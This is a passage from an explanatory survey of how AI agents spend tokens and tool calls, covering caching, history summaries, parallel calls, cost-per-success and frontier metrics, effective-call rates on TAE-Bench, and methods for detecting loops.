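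Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Break the Cache*, measured the effect of caching on web research tasks with a fixed prompt of 10,000 tokens. With the best caching method for each of four models, costs fell by 41% to 80%, and the first token of a reply arrived 6% to 31% sooner. However, caching the whole conversation made GPT-4o about 9% slower to start replying than no caching, while caching only the fixed instructions made it 31% faster.

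With caching, a token's cost also depends on when it enters the conversation. Weinberger and Hozez estimate the cost of one token of tool output as

$$c = p_{\text{new}}\,(\mu_w + N\mu_r),$$

where $\mu_w$ and $\mu_r$ are the prices of cache writes and cached input relative to new input, and $N$ is the number of later rounds that read the token. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, $\mu_w$ is 1.25 and $\mu_r$ is 0.1. A token that enters the prompt in the first of 20 rounds then costs 3.15 times the normal input price, while one that enters in the last round costs 1.25 times. Long tool results are thus most expensive early in a run.

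### Summarising the history

A harness can shorten the prompt by summarising old messages or deleting old tool results. Suppose the harness prompts the model after round 20 of the 40-round run to replace its 20,000 tokens of history with a 2,000-token summary. The table compares token use, excluding the agent's ordinary output, which is the same in both 40-round runs.

| Run | Input tokens | Fable 5.2, no caching | Fable 5.2, caching | Sonnet 4.5, caching |
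|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 rounds | 290,000 | $2.32 | $0.29 | $0.17 |
| 40 rounds | 980,000 | $7.84 | $0.63 | $0.45 |
| 40 rounds with a summary | 645,000 | $5.24 | $0.66 | $0.38 |

The summary removes a third of the input. With caching, it lowers the total cost by about 14% at Sonnet 4.5's prices but raises it by about 5% at Fable 5.2's, because generating the summary is expensive and the cached text it replaces was already very cheap to read.

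In *Beyond Token Savings*, Satish, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested 65 ways of shortening the history in nearly 35,000 runs with three small open models. The table gives results for Qwen3.5-35B on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Tokens, cost and time are relative to runs with the full history, and the cost estimate covers input only.

| What the harness does | Tasks solved | Tokens | Cost | Time |
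|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the full history | 53.0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Deletes old tool results once the history is long | 53.7% | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Deletes old tool results after every round | 51.3% | about 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Summarises the whole history once it is long | 42.0% | 0.59 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

All three methods save about 40% of the tokens, but only the first saves much money. Deleting results after every round keeps changing the start of the prompt, so the provider can rarely reuse what it has cached. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, methods that used about a third as many tokens as keeping everything took 20% to 80% longer, partly because the model spent time writing summaries.

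These results don't rule out summarising in long runs. The harness shortened Qwen's history at about 15,000 tokens, while many commercial agents wait until the context window is at least half full. When Satish and colleagues raised the threshold from 10,000 to 20,000 tokens in a smaller test, summarising became cheaper and Qwen solved more tasks. The effect of shortening the history also depends on the model. Deleting tool results after every round barely affected Qwen's success rate but cut Devstral's from 55.7% to 38.7%.

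Shortening tool results before they reach the model can also increase costs. Weinberger and Hozez, of the software company PointFive, tried several such methods in Claude Code. The most aggressive removed 38.4% of the tokens in tool results but raised the bill by 6.8%. Agents sometimes responded to the missing text by running more searches and tests, and the model had to process the whole conversation again in each extra round. The potential savings were also small. In 1,212 sessions they analysed, tool results accounted for only 3.3% of the cost, compared with 74.7% for the fixed instructions and tool definitions. These sessions averaged about ten requests to the model, and tool results would probably account for a larger share of the cost in longer ones.

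### Several calls in one round

An agent can also reduce its input by making several calls in one round. Suppose it has to make 20 calls that each add 1,000 tokens. With one call per round, it reads 290,000 tokens. With four calls per round, it needs only five rounds and reads 65,000 tokens to get the same results. This works only if the calls don't depend on each other.

*E-Bench* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 323 tasks in simulated versions of a game, a music service and a meeting planner. Many tasks require dozens of independent lookups, such as checking the schedules of several employees. Grok-4.5 and Seed-2.1-Pro made about two tool calls per round and used an average of 1.18 million tokens per task. Models that made at least four calls per round averaged 0.44 million.

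These models differ in other ways, so the comparison alone doesn't prove that parallel calls caused the saving. But the size of the gap fits the formula, in which input is roughly proportional to the number of rounds if the total amount of material is fixed. On the 265 tasks for which Zheng and colleagues published round counts, Grok-4.5 and Seed-2.1-Pro averaged 28 rounds and the other nine models averaged about 11. This 2.6-fold difference in rounds is close to the 2.7-fold difference in tokens.

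The cheapest models did not always use the fewest tokens. Grok-4.5 used 1.12 million tokens per task, which cost $0.50. Claude Opus 4.8 took just over a third as many rounds but cost $3.40 per task, mainly because its tokens were more expensive. Each model solved about two thirds of the tasks.

Letting the models call tools from code cut the average number of rounds from 14.9 to 9.9. Opus 4.8's cost fell much further, to $0.83. A program keeps intermediate results out of the conversation, so it reduces $d$ as well as $n$. Success rates also rose for all 11 models.

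### Token use in 16,000 bug-fixing runs

The most detailed study of where agents spend tokens is *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran eight models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, four times each, using the OpenHands harness. The models were Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-Coder, all now superseded.

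On average, a bug-fixing task used about 3,500 times as many tokens as a coding puzzle that the model answered in one round, and 1,200 times as many as a conversation about code. In Bai and colleagues' set-up, OpenHands sent the unchanged history again in every round, so input grows quadratically if each round adds a similar amount of text. They attribute the gap in token use to the "exponential growth of input tokens", but this description is wrong for their set-up because exponential growth would require each round to add text in proportion to the length of the existing conversation.

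In a detailed cost analysis of Claude Sonnet 4.5, cached input was the largest category in every phase of the work, in both tokens and dollars. In one run traced round by round, the cost of cached input rose steadily, while sudden cost increases came from rounds in which the agent opened new files, ran tests or wrote scripts.

For Sonnet 4.5, an output token costs 50 times as much as a cached input token, so cached input costs more in total only if the model reads more than 50 cached tokens for every token it writes. Bai and colleagues give a ratio of about 80, but that matches GPT-5's prices.

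In shorter runs, output can be the larger expense. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) ran Kimi K3, which had the same prices, on five tasks from the same benchmark. The model read about 35 cached tokens for each one it wrote, and output made up 2.7% of the tokens but 51.1% of the cost. With Fable 5.2, cached reads cost as much as output when the agent reads 200 cached tokens for each token it writes, so reducing output now matters more than in Bai and colleagues' experiment.

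Token use also differed between models. Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5. The models ranked similarly on the 230 tasks that all of them solved, so the gap wasn't due to some models attempting harder problems. On the 100 tasks that none of them solved, most models used more tokens than on the solved ones. The increase was less than half a million tokens per task for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, but about two million for Kimi-K2. Agents seem to be poor at recognising when they aren't making progress.

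Spending more on the same task did not reliably improve the result. Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs of each task by cost and found that accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest, then levelled off. The more expensive runs contained many more repeated views and edits of the same files. In the models that used the most tokens, about half of all file actions were repeats.

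This doesn't mean that a smaller token budget would have been enough. A run that goes wrong tends to last longer, so failure can cause high token use as well as result from it. Some repeats are also necessary, such as when an agent checks a file it has just edited.

Human estimates of difficulty correlated weakly with token use, with a rank correlation of 0.32. Of the tasks that experts expected to take a developer less than 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour.

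### How much identical runs differ

Bai and colleagues report in their abstract that runs on the same task can differ by "up to 30×" in total tokens. That figure is an extreme among thousands of sets of four runs. On average, the most expensive run in a set cost about twice as much as the cheapest.

Smékal reports a much smaller number, 1.34, for identical runs. This is a geometric standard deviation, which measures by what factor a single run typically differs from the average. If a task usually costs $1.00, about two thirds of runs would cost between $0.75 and $1.34. The ratio between the most and least expensive runs is larger on average, and it grows with the number of runs. If costs are log-normally distributed, that ratio would average about 1.9 among four runs and 2.8 among fifteen.

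The two studies therefore agree closely on ordinary variation. A 30-fold difference would be practically impossible with a standard deviation of 1.34, so the extreme cases probably involve runs that went quite differently, such as one where the agent gave up early and one where it kept retrying. Smékal's experiment would rarely have included such cases, because Kimi K3 solved four of the five tasks at least 98% of the time.

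The 2.7-fold difference in *E-Bench*, by contrast, is between the averages of different models. Rerunning each task would make that comparison more precise but wouldn't eliminate the difference.

Smékal also varied the task description, running each version 15 times at each of three levels of reasoning effort. Reducing a full specification to a short account of the user's problem raised the cost by 29.7% on average, with a 90% interval from 5% to 59%. The increase ranged from 13% on one task to 115% on another. The shorter description cut several hundred tokens from the prompt, but the agent took about 16% more rounds, probably to work out the missing details. The variation between identical runs stayed about the same.

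At low reasoning effort, however, the raw output of a failing test was the cheapest description on four of the five tasks, so more structure didn't always reduce cost. Reasoning effort affected cost more than the description did, with the average rising from $0.12 per run at the lowest setting to $0.56 at the highest.

### Predicting the cost of a task

Bai and colleagues asked each model to predict its own token use before attempting a task. The model could explore the code and run existing tests, but not fix the bug. The highest correlation between predicted and actual use was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens. All eight models underestimated their use, especially of input tokens. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4 spent over twice as much on predicting as on the task itself, while GPT-5.2 spent less than 6% as much.

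A trial run of a new task improves the estimate of its cost. Smékal used four tasks to learn how cost changes with the description and the reasoning effort, then predicted the costs of a fifth. The typical error was 161% without any run of the new task and 36% after one run, which cost 11 cents. The correlation between the predicted and actual costs of individual runs rose from 0.08 to 0.72.

Predicting a task's cost is easier after the agent has attempted it once. Such a prediction is useful when a company will run the task many times or is choosing between settings, but it comes too late to warn a user about the cost of a task that needs doing only once.

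## How to measure whether calls and tokens were well spent

A low token count doesn't show that an agent is efficient. In the two-orders example, an agent that lists the orders and then says it can't help uses few tokens but leaves the customer's request unresolved. A call can be worth making even if it finds no problem. Suppose the agent checks whether the warehouse has already shipped `W-107` before cancelling it. Usually it hasn't shipped, but if the check costs one cent and prevents a ten-dollar mistake once in a hundred cases, it prevents an average of ten cents in losses.

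Efficiency measures have to compare the calls and tokens an agent used with what it achieved. Some do this for whole runs and others for individual calls.

### Cost per success

The simplest measure is

$$\text{cost per success} = \frac{\text{average cost of an attempt}}{\text{success rate}}.$$

An agent that costs $0.30 an attempt and succeeds 60% of the time costs $0.50 per success, while one that costs $0.50 an attempt and succeeds 90% of the time costs $0.56. That $0.06 gap is within the margin of error. If the first agent's 60% comes from 100 tasks, its true cost per success could be anywhere from about $0.43 to $0.60.

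The measure also assumes that a failed attempt costs nothing beyond the tokens. If each failure causes a further loss $L$, for example because someone has to notice it and clean up, the cost per success becomes

$$\frac{c + (1-p)L}{p},$$

where $c$ is the cost of an attempt and $p$ is the success rate.

With these numbers, the more expensive agent becomes the better choice once a failure costs more than ten cents. Having a person spend a minute checking a failed run costs more than that. The more expensive agent costs 20 cents more per attempt and succeeds 30 percentage points more often, so when there is only one chance, as with an irreversible cancellation, it is worth the extra money if a success is worth more than 67 cents.

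Retrying also wastes the user's money on tasks that an agent fails every time, such as 28 of the bug-fixing tasks in Shen, Tang and colleagues' experiment.

Some benchmarks report the inverse ratio, successes per call or per token. *EgoBench* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) does this for 1,590 tasks in which an agent watches a short first-person video, talks to a simulated user and updates a database. A run succeeds if it includes every required call and leaves the database in the correct state. The table converts the results for four models, all now superseded, into calls and tokens per success.

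| Model | Success rate | Calls per success | Tokens per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.9% | 101 | 0.37 million |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 22.2% | 127 | 0.97 million |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 18.7% | 150 | 2.3 million |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 19.1% | 182 | 1.7 million |

These figures include the calls and tokens of failed runs, because those also cost money. Kimi-K2.6 needed fewer calls per success than Qwen3.5 but more tokens. It typically makes only a few calls per round, so the harness has to resend the video and the conversation more often, which adds tokens.

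The ratio is harder to interpret when the benchmark gives partial credit. *AgencyBench* (Li, Shi et al., 2026) divided each model's average score by its average token use on 32 long projects, such as building a game step by step. GPT-5.2 had the highest score of nine models, 56.5%, and used 3.4 million tokens per project. Qwen-3-235B had the lowest, 27.0%, and used 1.2 million. Qwen therefore gets about 23 points per million tokens and GPT-5.2 about 17.

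But many attempts that each score 27% don't add up to a finished project. Within two rounds of feedback, GPT-5.2 reached the pass mark 53.1% of the time and Qwen 9.4%. GPT-5.2 used about half as many tokens per pass as Qwen.

Even without partial credit, the ratio can be higher for an agent that few users would choose. *GenericAgent* (2026) compared three harnesses running Claude Sonnet 4.6 on SOP-Bench, a test of following standard operating procedures. Claude Code completed 85% of the tasks with 1.25 million tokens, for an efficiency score of 0.68. The paper's own harness completed all of them with 2.08 million tokens and scored 0.48. A company that needs its procedures followed every time would want the paper's harness despite its lower score.

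### The accuracy and cost frontier

An evaluator can avoid these problems by reporting accuracy and cost separately. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) proposed plotting one against the other to find the frontier, the agents that no other option beats on both.

A developer can also split tasks between agents. Sending half to the $0.30 agent and half to the $0.50 agent gives an average cost of $0.40 and a success rate of 75%. A third agent that costs $0.40 and succeeds 70% of the time is not on the frontier, because the mixture succeeds more often at the same cost, even though neither of the first two agents is both cheaper and more successful than the third. For this reason, Kapoor and colleagues draw the frontier as a curve that never bends inward.

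"AI Agents That Matter" plotted accuracy against cost for elaborate coding agents and simple strategies on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. One simple strategy asked the same model again, up to five times, whenever its program failed the example tests, and made the model's output more random with each retry. This strategy was about as accurate as the best elaborate agent. An agent called LATS cost over 50 times as much as this strategy without being significantly more accurate.

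The models are long obsolete, but the argument still applies. If an agent can check its answers, its developer can raise accuracy just by running more attempts, so higher accuracy alone doesn't prove that a design is better.

The same group later computed frontiers for nine benchmarks in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025). On ScienceAgentBench, a test of scientific data analysis, GPT-5 solved 30% of the tasks, while o4-mini solved 27% at about a fifth of the cost. GPT-5 therefore cost about 4.5 times as much per solved task.

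The best combination of model and harness depends on the task. *JIT-Agent* (2026) describes a harness that adapts itself to each task. It scored 85.1 at $0.066 per question on a set of research questions with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, while the best fixed harness scored 80.4 at $0.131. On a second benchmark, the adaptive harness cost 14.9% less than Claude Code but scored lower, and both were on the cost-score frontier.

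Measuring spending in dollars instead of tokens can also lead to a very different conclusion. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), 23 agents reviewed design proposals for software such as Linux and Kubernetes, and judge models compared their comments with those of the projects' own experts. The agents' scores had a rank correlation of 0.80 with cost, but only 0.05 with either the number of tokens or the number of tool calls. Price probably explains most of the difference, because stronger models tend to cost more per token, so the cost of a run partly reflects which model the developer chose.

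The correlation of 0.05 is too uncertain to show whether extra work helps. With 23 agents, its 95% interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.45, and many of the agents are the same model at different levels of reasoning effort. The correlation also combines opposite trends. As reasoning effort rose, Claude models used more tokens and scored higher, while Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 used more tokens and scored lower. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.274 at high effort, which cost $0.47 per task, and 0.447 at maximum effort, which cost about ten times as much. Developers deciding how much effort to pay for therefore need the trend for the model they are using.

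### Giving credit for individual calls

Costs and success rates don't show which calls helped. *Beyond Task Success* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, November 2026) introduced the benchmark TAE-Bench to measure this. Its 191 tasks use materials such as spreadsheets, photographs and audio. In the 148 routine tasks, the agent follows given rules, for example by applying a reimbursement policy to receipts. In the 43 strategy tasks, it also has to work something out, such as which holiday calendar explains the hours recorded in a spreadsheet. All 27 models ran in the same harness with the same 27 tools.

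The method works as follows:

1. Three people solve each task independently.
2. Reviewers pool the facts they used and check them against the source materials.
3. The reviewers turn these facts into an evidence graph. Each node is a fact, an intermediate result or a required change to the environment, and links show which nodes support which.
4. Each node gets a check, which a program uses to test whether a tool result or a change of state provides that piece of evidence.
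5. An agent attempts the task, and a program labels each of its calls.

In one expense audit, for example, a receipt and the company's rule on alcohol are two nodes that together support a third, the decision to classify the claim as alcohol. The graph doesn't specify a tool, so the agent can satisfy the receipt node by extracting the text or looking at the photograph.

The program uses four labels:

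- Error: the call failed.
- Repeat: an earlier successful call used the same tool and arguments.
- Effective: the call provided evidence that no earlier call had provided, or prepared for a call that did.
- Redundant: the call succeeded but did neither.

Writing a script counts as preparation only if the agent later runs it and the result leads to new evidence. The effective interaction rate is the share of calls labelled effective, averaged over the tasks that the agent solved:

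$$\text{EIR} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{\tau \in S}\frac{U_\tau}{T_\tau},$$

where $S$ is the set of solved tasks, $U_\tau$ is the number of effective calls on task $\tau$, and $T_\tau$ is the number of all calls except the one that submits the answer.

Here is how the labels would apply to a hypothetical run of the two-orders task. The agent has extra tools for saving and running files and for checking shipments. The graph contains the customer's identity, the open orders, their totals, the cancellation and the refund.

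| Call | Result | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the customer | `C-31` | Effective |
| 2. List the open orders | `W-104` and `W-107` | Effective |
| 3. Save a program that adds up the orders | Saved | Effective, as preparation |
| 4. Run the program | 6345 and 6410 | Effective |
| 5. Check whether `W-107` has shipped | Not shipped | Redundant |
| 6. Cancel `W-107` | Cancelled | Effective |
| 7. Refund "64.10" | Error: the amount must be a whole number | Error |
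| 8. Refund 6410 | Refunded | Effective |
| 9. List the open orders again | Only `W-104` | Repeat |

Six of the nine calls are effective, so the rate for this run is 67%.

### What the effective interaction rate can miss

Calls 5 and 9 were sensible precautions. Without them, the rate would have been 86%, so a less careful agent would have scored higher. Call 5 would have earned credit if the reviewers had put the shipping status in the graph, but call 9 couldn't have earned any, because the program labels a call as a repeat without checking its result. An agent that reruns the same test command after fixing a bug gets no credit for the second run. CAREFUL-Bench avoids this problem in its count of repeated reads by excluding reads that follow a change of state.

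The graph may also leave out useful exploration, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. In one geometry puzzle, Kimi-K3.1-Pro found the answer by building several candidate shapes and comparing each with the picture. Only 8 of its 35 calls counted as effective, although some of the others were probably part of this search. All 27 models had lower rates of effective calls on strategy tasks than on routine ones. They may have wasted more calls on the harder tasks, or explored in ways the three human solvers didn't.

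We don't know how often the labels are wrong. Liu and colleagues would accept a program that missed up to 10% of the useful calls, but they don't report a measured miss rate. They describe an audit in which two people would label calls independently.

A perfect rate also doesn't mean the agent made as few calls as possible. An agent that opens 32 receipts one by one gets credit for 32 calls, while an agent that views them as four sheets of eight gets credit for four. If each also makes four useless calls, the first has a rate of 89% and the second 50%, even though the first made 36 calls and the second made 8. Evaluators therefore have to read the rate together with the number of calls.

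*Beyond the Final Answer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRACE, a method that measures efficiency without building graphs. TRACE stores every tool call and result in an evidence bank. After the agent answers, a judge model picks the smallest set of stored results sufficient to deduce the answer. The efficiency score is the size of that set divided by the total number of stored results.

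Kim and colleagues tested TRACE by inserting unnecessary steps into correct trajectories and checking whether judges could find them. On one dataset, GPT-4.1 labelled 94.2% of steps correctly with the evidence bank and 81.5% without it. On a second dataset, where the judge had to count the unnecessary steps exactly, the evidence bank made little difference to the larger models. Inserted steps may also be easier to spot than unnecessary steps an agent takes on its own.

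TRACE needs no human solutions, so an evaluator can use it on new tasks. But it has the same problem with precautions, because nobody needs the shipping check to deduce which order cost more. It also suits questions better than tasks that change data. The agent's final record in the two-orders task follows from the order list and the totals, so a judge could class the cancellation itself as unnecessary. Kim and colleagues add that a perfect score doesn't guarantee the shortest route, since TRACE measures waste only among the calls the agent made.

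### Calls, rounds and tokens on TAE-Bench

Agents that solve the same number of tasks can differ widely in how much work they do. The table compares GPT-6 Astra with Kimi-K3.1-Pro on the strategy tasks and with GPT-6.1 Terra on the routine ones. Calls, rounds and tokens are averages per task and include failed runs.

| Model and tasks | Solved | Calls | Rounds | Tokens | Effective interaction rate |
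|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, strategy | 28 of 43 | 26.2 | 28 | 934,000 | 52.4% |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro, strategy | 28 of 43 | 62.4 | 51 | 4,850,000 | 33.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, routine | 138 of 148 | 14.7 | 16 | 331,000 | 81.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, routine | 138 of 148 | 18.6 | 9 | 224,000 | 72.1% |

On the strategy tasks, Astra did better than Kimi on every measure of effort. The two models didn't necessarily solve the same 28 tasks, though, and each had only one run per task.

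On the routine tasks, the measures ranked the models differently. Terra made more calls than Astra, and fewer of them were effective, but it used a third fewer tokens because it made about two calls per round. Across all 27 models, the number of rounds predicted token use better than the number of calls did. In the typical model, doubling the rounds roughly tripled the tokens.

Terra's lower token count may not mean a lower bill. On the 158 tasks that both models solved, Astra read about 69,000 more cached tokens per task, while Terra used about 4,300 more tokens of other kinds, which cost more per token. At GPT-6.2 Astra's prices, 69,000 cached tokens cost just under 3 cents, and 4,300 new input tokens cost just over 3 cents. A fair comparison would need each model's own prices and the exact mix of tokens.

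An audit of 32 receipts shows how agents come to make such different numbers of calls. Four models all reached the right result.

| Model | How it read the receipts | Total calls | Total rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Combined them into four sheets | 14 | 12 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 32 text-recognition calls in 2 rounds | 50 | 9 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 32 text-recognition calls in 4 rounds | 73 | 17 |
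| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 32 text-recognition calls in 8 rounds | 85 | 58 |

Sol needed the fewest calls because each one covered more material, and Terra needed the fewest rounds because it made many calls at once. DeepSeek's problem was mostly in the work other than reading receipts. If it had read the receipts in two rounds like Terra, it would still have needed 52 rounds, because the rest of the task took 50. A developer who saw only the totals might tell DeepSeek to make more calls at once, which would help little. This is a single task, so it illustrates the differences but doesn't show how common they are.

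### Comparing agents on tasks that both solved

An agent's average number of calls per successful run depends on which tasks it solves. An agent that solves only easy tasks may average fewer calls than one that also solves hard tasks, even if it uses more calls on every task that both solve. Liu and colleagues therefore also compared pairs of models on the tasks that both had solved. On 158 such tasks, Astra averaged 15.2 calls and Terra 18.9, with a 95% interval for the difference of 2.8 to 4.8 calls. On the 105 tasks that both Gemini models solved, Gemini 4 Argon averaged 16.4 calls and Gemini 3.8 Flash 36.0.

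Comparing two agents only on tasks both solved is fairer, but it introduces selection bias. The hardest tasks drop out because at least one agent usually fails them. With one run per task, a task that an agent rarely solves is included only if that run succeeded, and the run may have gone unusually well. The set of tasks also changes with each pair, so the gap between one pair of agents isn't directly comparable with the gap between another. Only 18 of the 191 tasks were solved by all 27 models, which is too few for a good comparison of all the models at once.

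Comparing two agents only on the tasks they both solved can hide most of the difference in how many calls they make. Kimi-K3.1-Pro and the older Kimi-K3 both solved 127 of 191 tasks, 114 of them routine. On those 127 tasks, the newer model averaged 27.0 calls and the older one 29.7. On all 191, the averages were about 39 and 50. The gap was widest on the 25 tasks that both models failed, where the newer one averaged 74 calls before stopping and the older one 114.

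The effective interaction rate doesn't capture this either, because it covers only successful runs. Kimi-K3 had a higher rate than Kimi-K3.1-Pro on both routine and strategy tasks, but it used 77% of its tokens on the 31% of tasks it failed. Counting all runs, Kimi-K3 used about 7.2 million tokens per success, compared with 2.0 million for Kimi-K3.1-Pro.

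## Detecting and explaining loops

Kimi-K3 averaged 114 calls before it stopped on the tasks that both it and its successor failed. That count doesn't show whether the agent was exploring or repeating itself. To find out, an evaluator needs a definition of a loop that a program can apply to a trajectory.

### An exact definition

Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, define a loop as a tool call that repeats an earlier one with the same arguments and gets the same result. Let $a_t$ be the call at step $t$, $o_t$ its result, and $\kappa$ a function that removes differences in spacing and argument order. Each step has a signature $x_t = (\kappa(a_t), o_t)$. Step $t$ is a looping action if its signature is already among those of the earlier steps:

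$$x_t \in \{x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}\}.$$

An action counts as looping only if its result matches the result of an earlier call byte for byte. The earlier call can be anywhere in the run. A looping run has at least one looping action, and the loop rate is the share of runs that loop.

In one example, an agent counts clusters of online servers on a grid. One tool finds the next unvisited server and another marks a server as visited. The agent ran the same search three times and got the same server each time, because it had not marked that server. The second and third searches are looping actions. The agent later marked the server, so a run that loops doesn't necessarily stay stuck.

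The definition separates loops from some similar behaviour, but not from all of it.

| Behaviour | Example | Does it count as a loop? |
|---|---|---|
| Polling | The agent checks every minute whether an order has shipped, and the answer is always "not shipped" | Yes, even if waiting is the right thing to do |
| Retry after a timeout | The first call times out and the second returns the order | No, but a second identical timeout would count |
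| Reworded search | The agent searches for "refund policy", then for "policy on refunds" | No, even if the results are the same |
| Alternation between two states | The agent opens order A, then B, then A, then B | Yes, from the third call, if neither order has changed |
| Long but productive work | The agent reads fifty different orders | No |

Polling is hard to classify. The second "not shipped" is the same text as the first, but the agent learns from it that nothing has happened in the meantime. Repeated writes are also a problem. If an agent refunds 6410 cents twice and the shop replies "refunded" both times, the second refund counts as a step that added no information, even though the customer has received the money twice.

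### The detector on a six-step run

Suppose the agent in the two-orders example can also check shipments, and makes these six calls.

| Step | Call | Result | Earlier identical call | Looping action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | List the open orders | `W-104` and `W-107` | None | No |
| 2 | Check the shipment of `W-107` | Error: timeout | None | No |
| 3 | Check the shipment of `W-107` | Not shipped | Step 2, with a different result | No |
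| 4 | List the open orders | `W-104` and `W-107` | Step 1, with the same result | Yes |
| 5 | Cancel `W-107` | Cancelled | None | No |
| 6 | List the open orders | `W-104` | Steps 1 and 4, with different results | No |

Only step 4 is a looping action. Step 3 is a successful retry, and step 6 confirms that the cancellation worked. One looping action is enough to make this a looping run, although the agent has made no serious mistake.

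### How other detectors differ

Many harnesses compare calls but not their results. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the simplest version, which reports a loop whenever two identical calls occur within a set window of steps. With a window of six or more steps, this check would flag steps 3, 4 and 6, and two of those flags would be false alarms.

A higher threshold reduces false alarms but doesn't remove them. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, a coding agent whose harness checks for three identical calls among the last 20. That check would fire at step 6 and skip the call, so the agent wouldn't see that only `W-104` is still open.

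One advantage of ignoring results is that the harness can intervene before it executes a repeated call. A detector that compares results has to let the repeat happen first, even if that means issuing a second refund.

OpenHands' *Agent Stuck Detector* compares both calls and results, but flags a loop only after the same pair has occurred four times. If the call keeps returning an error, three repeats are enough. A separate rule covers two calls that alternate for at least six cycles. None of these rules would flag the six-step run. The detector also compares the thought that accompanies each action, so an agent could avoid detection by explaining the same call differently each time.

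Other detectors look for a lack of progress instead of repetition. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* also suggests checking whether the state has stayed the same for several steps. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) has a language model read the trajectory and mark the steps where the agent got stuck, including stretches without "meaningful progress".

| Detector | Typical false alarm | Typical miss |
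|---|---|---|
| Same call and result, anywhere in the run | Polling a job that is still running | A repeated call whose result contains the current time |
| Same call three times in the last 20 | Rerunning a test after each edit | Identical calls that are ten or more steps apart |
| Same call and result four times (OpenHands) | Polling a job four times | A cycle of three different calls |
| No change of state for several steps | Reading many files before the first edit | An agent that keeps making an edit and undoing it |
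| A model's judgement of progress | Slow exploration that later pays off | Busy work that looks useful |

Developers can correct some of these errors for individual tools. OpenRouter's *Doom Loop Detection* lets them choose which arguments must match, so that calls that differ only in their timestamps can still count as repeats. It also counts several identical calls in one round as one, because the model made them before seeing any of their results.

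Looser matching would catch reworded calls, but it can also flag a lot of ordinary work. Chen and colleagues found near-duplicates, such as calls with a small change to one argument, in 76% of Qwen3-8B's tasks, and they were more common in the tasks that the agent solved. But those tasks often require a systematic search through similar calls, so near-duplicates may be more likely to indicate a problem in web research.

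### Rising token use is not proof of a loop

An agent's input grows every round even if it never repeats itself. In the earlier example with a 5,000-token prompt and 1,000 new tokens per round, the agent processes 290,000 input tokens over 20 rounds. That total is the same whether it opens 20 different files or the same file 20 times, although the first run has no looping actions and the second has 19.

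A loop can even use relatively few tokens. If an agent polls a job 20 times and each call and its result together add only 100 tokens, it reads 119,000 tokens in total, less than half as many as the agent that read 20 different files.

Unusually high token use is still a good reason to inspect a run, because the bug-fixing runs that used the most tokens contained many repeated file views. But the evaluator has to compare the actual calls and results to confirm a loop.

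### Why summaries lead to repeated calls

Chen and colleagues tested agents on CodeGym, a benchmark that turns programming problems into tool-use tasks. In one condition, the agent kept its full history. In the other, the harness replaced all but the six most recent messages with a summary whenever the history exceeded 4,096 tokens for the Qwen and Llama models or 1,400 for Gemini. The table shows the loop rates.

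| Model | Full history | With summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.0% | 57.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 33.3% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.0% | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.0% | 43.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3% | 34.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 40.0% | 52.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 34.0% | 36.0% |

Summaries clearly increased looping in most of these models, but not in Llama, and the small rise for Flash-Lite could be chance. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, looping increased 1.6-fold over all 300 tasks. Chen and colleagues report a 2.9-fold increase, but that figure compares all full-history runs with only those summarised runs that were long enough to trigger a summary, and longer runs loop more anyway.

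They then tested directly whether a missing record makes the agent repeat itself. For each of 300 histories from Qwen3-8B's runs, they had the model choose its next action eight times with the record of its last call and eight times without it. The model repeated that call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without. Since only the record changed, this is strong evidence that losing it causes immediate repeats.

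Missing records don't explain every loop. When the harness summarised part of the history, 25.2% of Qwen3-8B's runs repeated a call that was still in the context verbatim, close to the 29.0% loop rate with the full history. Most of the additional loops involved calls that the harness had summarised. Even when the summaries included an explicit list of past calls, the agent looped in 52% to 63% of runs, depending on the format.

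*Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found similar effects in AppWorld, a set of simulated phone and web applications. The researchers stopped runs at 590 points where the harness was about to write a summary, then continued from the same environment state with and without the summary. On the first action after that point, the agent made about 11 more blocked or failed calls per 100 with the summary than without it. It also repeated earlier calls more often with the summary, by about 3 per 100 on the first action and by a larger margin on the second.

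Summaries also made the agent less likely to stop when it had finished. When Min and colleagues gave it the context from just before the end of a run, with a limit of about 2,000 tokens, it stopped in 44.6% of samples with a summary and 66.6% with the full history. When the harness dropped the oldest messages instead, it stopped in 77.2%. Keeping recent messages verbatim may therefore help an agent track its progress through a task better than a summary does.

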